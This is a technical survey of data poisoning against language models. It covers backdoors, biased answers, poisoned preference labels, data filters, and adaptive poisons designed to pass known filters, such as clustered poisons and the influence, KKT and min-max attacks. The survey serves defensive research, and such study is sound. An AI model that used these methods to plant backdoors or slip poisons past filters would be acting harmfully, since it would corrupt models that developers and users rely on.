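# Adaptive data poisons: stealth, potency and filters the attacker knows

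## How data poisoning works and what data filters look for

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data, without altering the model directly. The attacker adds examples to the training set or alters existing ones, and the developer unknowingly trains the model on them. Each added or altered example is called a *poison*, and the *poisoning rate* is the share of poisons in the training set. The practice is older than language models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that learned to recognize computer worms.

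The natural defence is a *data filter*, a rule that removes suspicious examples before training (older papers call this data sanitization). An attacker who knows the filter can respond with an *adaptive poison*, which is designed to pass it. How much harm the poison can still do depends on whether the features that make it effective also make it detectable.

### Post-training data and who can reach it

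Large language models learn in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text scraped from the internet. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant, using much less data that is chosen much more carefully. An *instruction-response pair* is a request with a good answer. Developers train the model to give similar answers, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. A *preference pair* is a request with two answers and a label that marks the better one. Developers either use these labels to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the language model, or train the language model on the pairs directly. Learning from such comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

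These datasets are small by the standards of the field. Alpaca, a public instruction set used in much of the poisoning research, holds about 52,000 pairs, and many specialized sets hold a few thousand. A few dozen bad examples are a measurable share of a dataset this small, but a negligible share of a web scrape.

Poisoned examples are also easy to get into training data. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe an attacker who publishes and promotes a dataset, or who sells annotation services to the developer. Ordinary users can also insert poisoned examples, because companies train on what users send them. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two cases. Where contributors submit finished transcripts, the attacker writes both the request and the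 answer. Where a provider keeps conversations with its own chatbot, the attacker writes only the requests and has to coax the chatbot into producing the answers.

An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset still needs somebody to train on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that also raises the developer's score on a public benchmark, which is a good reason to use it. Scores went up in all 30 combinations of task, model family and scenario tested, and the planted behaviour worked on 82% to 100% of test inputs, at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. Poisoning a coding agent can do more harm than a wrong answer would. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security analysis, describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to an attacker running code on somebody else's machine.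 No data filter will find a tampered checkpoint, though. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this model poisoning, since the attacker controls the training itself.

An attacker can poison preference data by injecting new pairs or by flipping the labels on existing ones, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists published attacks of both kinds. Flipping a label leaves the text unchanged. In RankPoison, an attack that *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes, a malicious annotator flips labels so that the trained model writes noticeably longer answers. *SAFER* (2025) cites Pathmanathan and colleagues, who planted backdoors with only 0.5% poisoned preference data, and Junlin Wu and colleagues,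 who manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of the labels. Honest annotators often disagree, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out, so a label that looks wrong is weak evidence of an attack.

### What attackers want

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. This is the oldest aim and probably the least worrying for a language model, because the damage shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures that every developer checks. According to NIST, attackers who simply flip labels may need to alter a large percentage of the data to do this.

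A *backdoor* is a subtler attack in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger*, a feature the attacker chose, and then behaves as the attacker intended. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model judge any text containing an example trigger, the name "James Bond", as positive, however hostile the text was. With 100 mislabelled poisons among roughly 5,000 training examples, their 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative test inputs that contained the name, while its accuracy on other inputs did not fall. That percentage is the *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs on which the trained model does what the attacker wants.

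Wan and colleagues also tried poisons with correct labels, which would get past a human checking the data by hand. With these, 100 poisons gave 55.6%, and even 400 gave only 77.6%. In this experiment, the attacker gave up some *potency* (how much a given number of poisons changes the model in the intended way) to gain some *stealth* (how hard it is for a stated detector to tell the poisons from clean data).

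Poisoning a model to steer its opinions is similar to planting a backdoor, except that the trigger is a whole topic instead of a word. Yan and colleagues replaced 52 of Alpaca's training examples with questions about Joe Biden and negatively slanted answers. This raised the share of negative answers to test questions about Biden from 0% to 40%. Ordinary users set off this behaviour by asking ordinary questions, and they have no reason to suspect anything.

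A more unusual goal is to make a model leak questions that other people contributed. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, 50 poisons raised the share of these questions that one model reproduced almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%.

### Ten poisons with no filter in the way

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested what poisons do when nobody filters the data. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, each on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poisons from another task, such as writing a poem from a title. In that example, the poisoned answers were passable poems that mentioned something the attacker had picked, such as a particular year or country. The attack counted as a success if the trained model mentioned the same thing, or something of the same category, in a new poem.

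Sun and colleagues ran 16 versions of the poison against every model. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against 11 of the 12 models, each in its most vulnerable configuration, and reached 91.5% in the worst case. On unrelated tasks, the planted content appeared about 0.5% of the time on average. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by about a point, so a developer who checked only benchmarks would have missed the poisoning and released the models.

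The 70% figure is the best of 16 tries on the easiest of three target tasks. The mean over all versions and models on that task was 38.8%, which is closer to what an attacker unable to test versions first could expect. On the other two tasks, the means were 22.0% and 12.3%.

The training method mattered even more. Nearly all the results use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. When Sun and colleagues updated all of a model's weights instead, mean success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% with LoRA. They think LoRA concentrates the poison's signal. That may be right, but it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to LoRA, because the full fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate ten times lower. Wan and colleagues had found that a tenfold cut in the learning rate reduced their own attack's success from 92.8% to 29.9%.

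Still, ten examples are very few, and a person could read them in a few minutes if they knew which ten to read.

### Three kinds of filter

According to NIST, data filters are based on the premise that poisons typically differ from data that attackers do not control. The common filters vary in which differences they look for.

Perplexity filters look for odd wording. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability in the light of the tokens before it. For a text of *L* tokens,

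$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as for a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The filter removes any text that scores above a threshold. This assumes that poisons read strangely, as early ones did. Fendley and colleagues mention triggers as crude as a stray "cf" dropped into a sentence. The assumption is much weaker when the attacker uses a language model to write the poisons, as Sun and colleagues did. They also used a second model to select the most natural drafts.

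Wan and colleagues tried a related method. They trained a model briefly on the suspect data, computed its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on each example's answer, and removed the examples with the highest loss. This can catch a fluent example with a wrong label, which a filter based on ordinary perplexity might well miss.

Embedding filters compare examples by their embeddings rather than their wording. An *embedding* is the list of numbers by which a model represents an example, and it can be treated as a point in space, with similar examples close together. The filters rely on poisons lying apart from the clean points or forming a cluster of their own. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested four well-known methods of this kind. One of them, Isolation Forest, looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. Another, Activation Clustering, sorts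 the points into groups, one of which may hold the poisons, since poisons that serve one purpose should have something in common. But there must be enough poisons to form a group, and NIST notes that data filtering works better against attacks that control a fairly large part of the data.

The third approach is to use a *model judge*, a language model that reads training examples and decides whether they look suspicious. This assumes that a competent reader can see what is wrong with a poison. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the quality of every pair. They reasoned that the poisons should get low marks because an answer slanted against Biden is a poor reply to a neutral question. In most of their settings, the majority of poisons did get low marks.

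Draganov and colleagues used a judge in two ways. In the basic version, the judge first searched 1,000 examples for suspicious themes and then removed every example that matched one. In the other version, the researchers gave the judge an exact description of the attack, including its target and method. This makes it an *oracle filter*, which has knowledge that no real defender would have. Oracle filters are useful for testing because if a judge misses the poisons even with this information, a judge without it will hardly do better.

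Another distinction cuts across these families. A *per-example filter*, such as perplexity from a fixed model, judges each example by itself, while a *dataset-level filter*, such as clustering, uses patterns across many examples. A model judge can be either, depending on whether it sees one example at a time or compares many. (Draganov and colleagues use "dataset-level" more loosely, for all their main filters.) A per-example filter cannot find poisons that are harmless individually and have an effect only in bulk. It also gives the same result for an example whatever dataset the example is in, so an attacker with a copy of the filter can test each poison in advance. The result of a dataset-level filter depends on the rest of the data, which the attacker may not have.

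### Hits and false alarms

A filter's *true positive rate* is the share of poisons it removes, and its *false positive rate* is the share of clean examples it removes. A filter that removed examples at random would have the same value for both, so a filter is useful only to the extent that its true positive rate is higher. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a perplexity threshold that did worse than random, removing 15% of the poisons and 18% of the clean examples.

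When poisons are rare, even a filter that catches them far more often than clean data can remove mostly clean data. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisons and 5% of clean data in a dataset like the one Yan and colleagues poisoned, where 52 of the 52,000 examples are poisons. It would remove about 47 poisons and 2,600 clean examples. Less than 2% of what it removed would be poison, so someone checking the removed examples by hand would read about 56 for each poison they found.

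In general, with poisoning rate ρ, true positive rate *T* and false positive rate *F*, the share of poison among the removed examples is

$$\frac{\rho T}{\rho T + (1-\rho)F}.$$

When the poisoning rate ρ is 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the flagged examples to be poison.

The high-loss filter of Wan and colleagues caught half of the poisons and removed 6.3% of the training set. Since about 2% of that set was poison, roughly one in six of the removed examples was poisoned. This filter was weaker than the imaginary one and had a similar false positive rate, but the share of poison among the examples it removed was about nine times higher. That difference is almost entirely due to the poisoning rate, which the attacker chooses.

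Throwing away 2,600 good examples often matters little if the dataset is large and repetitive. The ChatGPT grading that Yan and colleagues used kept only about 9,200 of some 52,000 examples, a cut that a developer might accept just to improve quality. But a filter that looks for unusual examples removes the most unusual clean data, including some rare material that the developer worked to collect.

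The poisons a filter misses also matter. After Wan and colleagues removed half of their poisons and retrained the model, the attack still succeeded 35.2% of the time.

### What the attacker knows

Each of these rates applies to a particular filter and set of poisons, and the poisons depend on what the attacker knew. At one extreme, the attacker knows nothing about the filter, or does not know that there is one. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker is close to this extreme. This attacker knows the dataset's subject area but not which model the developer is training, though they can practise on a model of their own. With more knowledge, an attacker might know the kind of filter, for example that the developer screens for perplexity, but not which model computes it or where the threshold lies. At the other extreme, the attacker has the exact filter and its threshold. NIST uses the terms black-box,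 gray-box and white-box for a similar scale that covers knowledge of the whole training system. It classes attacks that take account of the defences as white-box.

Security researchers usually assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows how the defense works. The habit comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about the system except the key. *Kerckhoffs's principle* suits data filters because people leave companies, documents leak, and a developer cannot replace a filtering pipeline as quickly as a key. Developers also have few embedding methods to choose from. The four that Draganov and colleagues tested are all public and date from 2008 to 2021, so an attacker who doesn't know which one a developer uses can prepare for all of them.

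Defences that didn't assume the attacker knew about them have a poor record. According to NIST, researchers kept publishing defences against weak attackers, and stronger attackers then broke them. Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 in a single study. Those defences were against doctored inputs to finished models, not against poisons, but NIST's conclusion that a defence should be tested against strong attacks designed for it easily carries over to poisoning.

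Assuming that the attacker knows the filter may be too pessimistic, since NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and many real attackers will be lazy or badly informed. A filter that stops only those attackers is still worth running. But if it catches 90% of poisons made without regard to it, its owner can't expect the same rate against poisons made to pass it.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows for a secret key. For a dataset-level filter, the rest of the training data can serve as something like a key if the attacker can't obtain it, but they can obtain a public dataset like Alpaca. A per-example filter with a fixed threshold has no comparable secret. An attacker who knows both the rule and the threshold can search for the most damaging example that passes the filter.

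## Adaptive poisons: treating a known filter as a constraint

A filter's *feasible set* is all the possible examples it would let through. An attacker who knows the filter searches this set for poisons.

### What makes a poison adaptive

The term "adaptive" comes from research on doctored inputs to finished models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and do). If the defender later changes the defence, the attacker may take the change into account. Similarly, a poison is adaptive to a particular filter if the attacker knew how the filter works and built the poison to fall inside the filter's feasible set. Nobody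 can tell from the text alone whether a poison is adaptive, because that depends on how it was made.

Many poisons look natural without being adaptive. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stealthy from adaptive attacks on regression models, which predict a number instead of a category. It uses "adaptive" for attacks on a specific defence. Its stealthy attacker does not know which defence the victim uses, and accepts less damage per poison so that the poisons stand out less. An attacker who knows the filter's threshold can treat it as a hard constraint on every poison, and has no reason to be more cautious than that. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to weigh damage against the risk of detection, and the right balance depends on how much risk they will take. In the paper's experiments,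 the stealthy poisons got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than one with no defence.

Correct labels don't make a poison adaptive either. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker changes some training images very slightly and leaves their correct labels in place. The changes are kept small so that a person checking the images sees nothing wrong, but a filter that compares images in some other way may still find the poisons. Yang and colleagues built a filter that compares images by the direction in which each one pushes the model during training. The poisons that made the attacks work became isolated by this measure, and removing isolated images greatly reduced the attacks' success.

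Some poisons pass a filter by luck. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), 1% of 10,000 training examples were poisons that taught a language model to refuse certain requests. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisons, about as many as removing half the data at random would have. The poisons were not designed to have low loss, but they had it because a model learns to refuse more easily than it learns to write a proper answer. Furukawa and Oprea's poisons also passed filters by luck. In a mix of 100 poisons and 5,040 clean examples, most configurations of three text anomaly detectors and a model judge found none of the poisons, and the best one missed more than half.

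If a poison passes a filter it wasn't designed to evade, changing the filter may well catch it. An adaptive attacker, though, will design new poisons to pass the new filter. A filter that misses non-adaptive poisons is still weak, since those should be easier to catch than adaptive ones.

A filter that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. When developers report that their filter withstood an adaptive attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried to break it.

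### The attacker's problem

*Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021; first posted in 2018) worked out the attacker's problem for linear classifiers. A linear classifier represents each example by a list of numbers *x*, such as how often each word occurs in an email. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and chooses between two classes by whether the total is positive or negative. The attacker wants the trained classifier to make as many mistakes as possible on ordinary test inputs.

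The attacker moves first, adding a set of poisons $D_p$ to the clean training set $D_c$. The defender receives the mixture, fits a filter to it, removes the outliers and trains on the rest. The attacker's problem is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{D_p}\quad & L_{0\text{-}1}(\hat\theta;\,D_{\text{test}})\\
\text{subject to}\quad & |D_p| = \epsilon\,|D_c|\\
& \beta = B(D_c\cup D_p)\\
& D_p\subseteq F_\beta\\
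& \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; L\big(\theta;\,(D_c\cup D_p)\cap F_\beta\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the top line, the attacker chooses poisons to maximize the share of the test set that the trained model, with parameters $\hat\theta$, gets wrong. The line below it limits the attacker to 100ε poisons for every 100 clean examples. Koh and colleagues never allowed more than 3 per 100.

In the next line, the defender fits the filter. A procedure *B* takes the mixed data and computes the numbers the filter needs, such as the average example of each class. These numbers, β, determine the feasible set $F_\beta$, which contains every possible example whose anomaly score is below the threshold. The line after that requires all the poisons to be in this set. In the last line, the defender trains on the data that passed the filter, finding the parameters with the lowest loss, which includes a penalty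 on large weights (regularization).

The attacker's problem is called two-level (or bilevel) because the defender's training run is an optimization inside the attacker's own. To know how harmful a set of poisons is, the attacker has to work out which model the defender would train on it, and that model changes whenever a poison moves. The feasible set, meaning the points that pass the filter, also depends on the poisons. Nobody can solve such a problem exactly at a useful size, so practical attacks use approximations.

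In line with the usual worst-case assumption, this attacker knows the clean data, the training procedure and the test set. Koh and colleagues found that the attacks stayed strong when the attacker lacked the test set.

### Five filters

Koh and colleagues attacked five filters, which differ in how they score an example *x* with label *y*.

| Filter | Anomaly score | What it assumes about poisons |
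|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | $\lVert x-\beta_y\rVert_2$, where $\beta_y$ is the average example of class *y* | They are far from the average example with the same label |
| Slab | $\lvert(\beta_{1}-\beta_{-1})^{\top}(x-\beta_y)\rvert$ | They are far from their class centre along the line that joins the two centres |
| Loss | $\ell_\beta(x,y)$, where β is a model trained on all the data | A model has trouble fitting them |
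| Low-rank residual | $\lVert(I-\beta\beta^{\top})x\rVert_2$, where β holds the main directions in which the data vary | They vary in directions in which clean data hardly vary |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from *x* to its 5th nearest neighbour | They have few close neighbours |

The slab filter refines the first filter, which measures distance to the class centre and counts every feature equally, including thousands of words unrelated to the label. The slab filter measures distance only along the direction that separates the classes. The loss filter closely resembles the high-loss filter that Wan and colleagues used on instruction data. The other four filters could run on embeddings as easily as on word counts.

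All five rely on the same argument, that poisons are likely to differ from clean data because those that resemble it should have little effect on the model.

### Poisons that hide one another

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to fool. If an attacker places one poison far from all the clean data, its 5th nearest neighbour is far away, so it gets a high score and the filter removes it. But if the attacker places six identical copies in that spot, each copy has five neighbours at a distance of zero. Each therefore gets a score of zero, the lowest possible, and the filter keeps all six.

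Crowding also helps against some of the other filters. A model tends to fit a spot that holds many poisons better than a spot that holds one, which lowers their loss. With enough poisons in an unusual direction, the low-rank filter may count that direction among the main ones. A handful of points can affect these filters, and an attacker who can add 3% to a training set of 4,137 emails has about 124 poisons.

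Koh and colleagues proved that, for common linear classifiers, an attacker gains nothing by spreading poisons across the feasible set instead of concentrating them. If the feasible set for each class is fixed and convex (any point on a straight line between two feasible examples is also feasible), an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisons can also produce it with only two distinct ones, one in each class, repeated as often as necessary.

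The reason is easiest to see for a support vector machine, a linear classifier that trains on the hinge loss

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max\big(0,\;1-y\,\theta^{\top}x\big).$$

A poison with positive loss pushes the parameters in proportion to $y\,x$, so ten such poisons with the same label have the same combined effect as ten copies of their average. The average is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and it also has positive loss. Poisons with zero loss don't push the parameters, so the attacker can merge all the effective poisons in a class into one repeated point. This greatly reduces the attacker's computation, because there are only two locations to optimize, one per class, instead of hundreds.

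### Writing the other filters as constraints

A filter based on distance to the class centre still removes a tight clump of poisons, because a few points hardly move an average. If an attacker adds poisons equal to 3% of a class, clumped at distance *r* from its centre, the centre moves toward them by about 0.03*r*, which leaves them about 0.97*r* away.

But a filter that hardly changes is easy to predict. The attacker can closely estimate the feasible set in advance, then search it for the most damaging points, which tend to be at its edge. In an earlier paper, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) let their algorithm place poisons anywhere in the feasible set, and it put most of them around a single point on the boundary. Text adds another constraint because the word counts in an email must be whole numbers, so Koh and colleagues randomly rounded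 them.

They approximated the two-level problem in three ways. The *influence attack* improves the poisons gradually. It estimates how a small change to a poison would alter the trained model's test loss, moves the poison in the most harmful direction, and brings it back if it has left the feasible set. The estimate uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of changing a training example without retraining the model. This attack is slow on large datasets and sometimes gets stuck where no small move increases the test loss.

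In the *KKT attack*, the attacker first chooses a bad model, called the decoy, and then looks for poisons that would make training produce it. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any solution of a constrained optimization must satisfy. Here they require the gradients from the clean data, the poisons and the regularization to cancel out at the decoy. Because the decoy is fixed, the attacker no longer has to recompute the defender's model every time a poison moves. The decoy needs a high error on the test set but a low error on the training data, or training would not settle on it.

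The *min-max attack* adapts the algorithm from the 2017 paper, which repeatedly picks the feasible example with the highest loss under the current model and then updates the model. This algorithm is fast, but a loss filter easily catches poisons chosen for high loss. Koh and colleagues therefore also required the poisons to have low loss under a decoy model.

### What 3% of poisons could do

With the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a support vector machine on the Enron spam dataset from 3% to 24%. On the IMDB dataset of film reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative, the error rose from 12% to 29%.

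The same filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tested. These attacks stayed within a budget and sometimes had to produce valid inputs, but they were not designed to evade filters. A developer who had tested only against these attacks would have had good reason to trust the filters.

Passing the filter is not enough to make a poison effective. Steinhardt and colleagues copied clean examples, flipped their labels, and kept only the copies inside the feasible set. These poisons all passed the filter but did little damage. The attack also needs to search the feasible set for the most damaging points.

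An attack like this is not very practical, since an ordinary accuracy check would reveal the damage. The experiments matter more for the general argument behind filtering, because Koh and colleagues showed that poisons can each pass a filter and still severely damage the model together.

### Why low loss and regularization gave no protection

A poison can pull the model away from what the clean data support and still have low loss, because the loss filter computes its scores with a model trained on the mixture, poisons included. If the poisons have moved that model, it fits them. An attacker who has chosen a decoy knows roughly which model training will produce, and can require every poison to have low loss under that model. The clean examples that the model now misclassifies each have a hinge loss of at least 1, so they are the ones that look suspicious.

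Yang and colleagues found something similar in neural networks. Dropping the images with the highest loss during training removed many clean images but failed to eliminate the poisons that made the attack work. When the victim trained a network from scratch, only about 8% of the poisons were responsible for the attack's success.

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization can make poisoning more damaging, although it looks like a more promising defence because smaller weights limit how much any single example can change the model. Under the hinge loss, a poison stops affecting training once the model fits it by a sufficient margin. A model with enough freedom can sometimes fit the poisons this well and still classify the clean data well. A strongly regularized model is less able to fit a few unusual points, so it can't do both, and the poisons continue to incur loss and influence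 training.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, came to a more favourable conclusion about regularization. In their experiments, the defender chose its strength by checking performance on a small set of trusted examples. The chosen strength rose as the attacker added poisons, which reduced the damage. Fixing the strength in advance worked less well, since too high a value reduced accuracy even without an attack and too low a value let the poisons do more harm. They warn against comparing their results directly with those of Koh and colleagues, because the two attackers have different powers. The results are still compatible, since increasing regularization blindly can backfire even if a defender with some trusted data can tell how much to use. Most of the benefit probably comes from the trusted data.

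### A limit on the damage under a fixed filter

A filter that has withstood every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues obtained a guarantee that covers even attacks nobody has thought of for *fixed filters*, whose feasible set *F* does not depend on the poisons. An example is a rule that accepts only documents made up of words from an approved list.

Suppose there are *n* clean examples and ε*n* poisons. The trained model's average loss on clean data is then at most about

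$$\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right].$$

Training minimizes the total loss on the clean data plus the poisons that passed the filter, so the trained model's total loss is no higher than that of any other model θ on the same data. The loss of θ on each poison is at most its loss on the worst example in the feasible set. Since losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean data alone is no higher than its total loss. Every choice of θ therefore gives an upper bound on the damage, and the defender can look for the lowest one.

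A dataset is safe if some model fits the clean data well and does not do badly on any feasible example. If such a model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a worst feasible loss of 0.2, then even poisons equal to 30% of the clean data can't push the loss above 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that the clean examples the filter removes do not matter much.

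Steinhardt and colleagues combined the class-centre and slab filters and tested them as an oracle filter, one given the true class centres. On a set of 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s, poisons equal to 30% of the clean data never raised the error above 4%, and the guaranteed limit was 7%. A set of dog and fish photographs was about as safe, with a guaranteed limit of 10%.

IMDB was much less safe. Poisons equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true class centres. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is positive. Each extra feature gives the attacker more room inside the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart. The guarantee was also looser, with a large gap between the limit and the worst attack found. The room a filter leaves therefore depends on the data as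 well as the rule, because a filter that keeps widely scattered clean data must also accept widely scattered poisons.

The calculation requires clean data, which someone filtering a suspect dataset does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for the design stage, when a developer can test a filter on known datasets.

### Filters fitted to poisoned data

Defenders usually have to estimate the class centres from the data they are filtering, so an attacker can use poisons to shift the centres of such a *fitted filter*. When Steinhardt and colleagues let their filter compute its centres from the mixed data, poisons equal to 30% of the clean set raised the error on the handwritten digits from 1% to 40%. The limit had been 7% when the same filter used the true centres. On the photographs, the error rose from 1% to 22%.

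In the digits attack, almost all the poisons were at a single location. They pulled the estimated centre of one class toward themselves, which rotated the line joining the two class centres. Because the slab filter measures distance along this line, it then accepted points far outside the original feasible set, including the poisons.

The effect depends on how many poisons the attacker adds. When poisons equalled 5% or less of the clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image sets were safe, because so few points cannot move a centre very far. The 3% attacks of Koh and colleagues did not need to move a centre, because they evaded the sensitive filters by clustering the poisons together and stayed within the limits of the stable ones.

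This complicates the case for using the rest of the training data as a secret key, because the attacker writes part of the data the filter learns from and so has some control over the key. Poisons can't change a filter fitted to a small trusted dataset, but the IMDB results show that poisons can still do considerable damage while passing a fixed filter.

### From linear classifiers to language models

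This framing applies to any filter. A perplexity threshold and a model judge each have a feasible set, which contains the poisons that pass the filter. The attacker's task is to find the most potent poisons in that set, even though nobody could write the judge's set as an equation.

Hiding in a crowd transfers less well. Deduplication removes identical copies, and Furukawa and Oprea deduplicated their data before scoring it. Poisons with a common purpose can still be close together in an embedding space without being copies, which would help them pass a nearest-neighbour filter. But Activation Clustering is designed to find separate clumps of similar examples, unlike the five filters that Koh and colleagues attacked. A defender who uses both kinds of filter makes the attacker's choice harder.

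The dramatic results for fitted filters are less worrying for language models, because attacks on instruction data typically use poisoning rates of 2% or less, too low to move an average much.

The mathematical guarantees don't carry over to neural networks. The argument for the limit on damage assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss. That is realistic for linear classifiers, whose convex loss has no suboptimal local minima, but not for neural networks, and Steinhardt and colleagues say that their limit does not hold there. An attacker might steer training into a bad solution even though a better one exists. The proof that two distinct poisons are enough also depends on the simple way examples affect a linear model.

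Even a valid limit would not rule out the attacks that matter most for language models, because it covers only average loss on ordinary inputs. If a trigger appears in one test input out of 10,000, a backdoor that works every time raises the overall error by 0.01 percentage points. A model could be well within the limit and still do whatever the attacker wants when the trigger appears.

The inner half of the two-level problem also takes far more computation, since the attacker has to predict the outcome of training a neural network. Methods for doing this are improving. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to calculate how changes to the training data affect the final model through an entire training run. By altering 1,000 of 40,000 images, its attack cut an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the strongest earlier method lowered it by less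 than one point. The attack did not have to pass a filter, and the method required a specially smoothed version of the training algorithm. The target was also an image classifier with a short training run, which is far from the scale of a large language model.

For now, an attacker on a language model needs little compute to check whether a poison passes a known per-example filter. Checking whether the poison works takes much more, because it requires a fine-tuning run, and the results are hard to guess, as Sun and colleagues' experiments showed. Some attackers avoid optimizing the poison altogether. Draganov and colleagues' poison, which survived 11 data-level defences, came from a general method for generating training data that works for many targets and models.

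Attacks on retrieved documents give some idea of what happens when feedback is quick. Many chatbots look up documents before answering, and an attacker can plant a misleading passage among them, with no training involved. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested a filter that spots such passages using the model's attention, which is how much weight it gives to each part of its input. Attackers who optimized their passages against this filter succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at best. They had to optimize every passage separately, which made the attack much slower.

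## Measuring stealth and potency, and the tradeoff between them

How much potency an attacker gives up for stealth depends on how the two are measured. Researchers measure each in at least three ways, and an attack can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### What counts as potency

The most common measure is the *effect at a fixed budget*, such as the 92.8% success rate that Wan and colleagues reached with 100 mislabelled poisons. Another is the *number needed* for a given effect. This is more informative once success is close to 100%, because an attack that needs 20 poisons can then have the same success rate as a much weaker one that needs 2,000. *Survival* is how much of the effect remains after the developer trains the model further or tries to repair it.

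An attack can have a large effect with few poisons and still not survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on 24,500 instruction examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, planted a backdoor that made the model comply more than 90% of the time when the trigger appeared. Preference training on clean data then cut this rate to almost zero.

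Attacks that are equally successful at first can also differ in how well they survive further training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German. They mixed the poisons into the training data in three ways, each with a success rate of nearly 100%. When they continued training on clean data only, the three backdoors faded at different speeds. One dropped faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depends on when the developer stops training.

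### What counts as stealth

*Example stealth* is how hard it is to tell a single poison from a clean example. *Dataset stealth* is how hard it is to tell that a dataset contains any poisons, even if nobody can say which examples they are. *Model stealth* is how hard it is to tell from a trained model's behaviour that someone poisoned it. Data filters work before training, so only example stealth and dataset stealth help poisons get past them. Model stealth matters after training, because a developer who finds a backdoor can discard the model and retrain.

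The usual measure for all of these is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned item (an example, dataset or model) a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC is specific to each detector, so when one detector has a low AUC, another may still have a high one.

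A poison can easily have one kind of stealth and lack another. Identical poisons can each pass a nearest-neighbour filter, but a search for duplicates shows that something is wrong with the dataset. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues used documents that began as ordinary text and then switched to random gibberish. These had almost no example stealth, since a person reading one would notice the gibberish immediately and a perplexity filter would very probably flag it. The attack still had good model stealth, because the trained models wrote normal text unless the trigger appeared.

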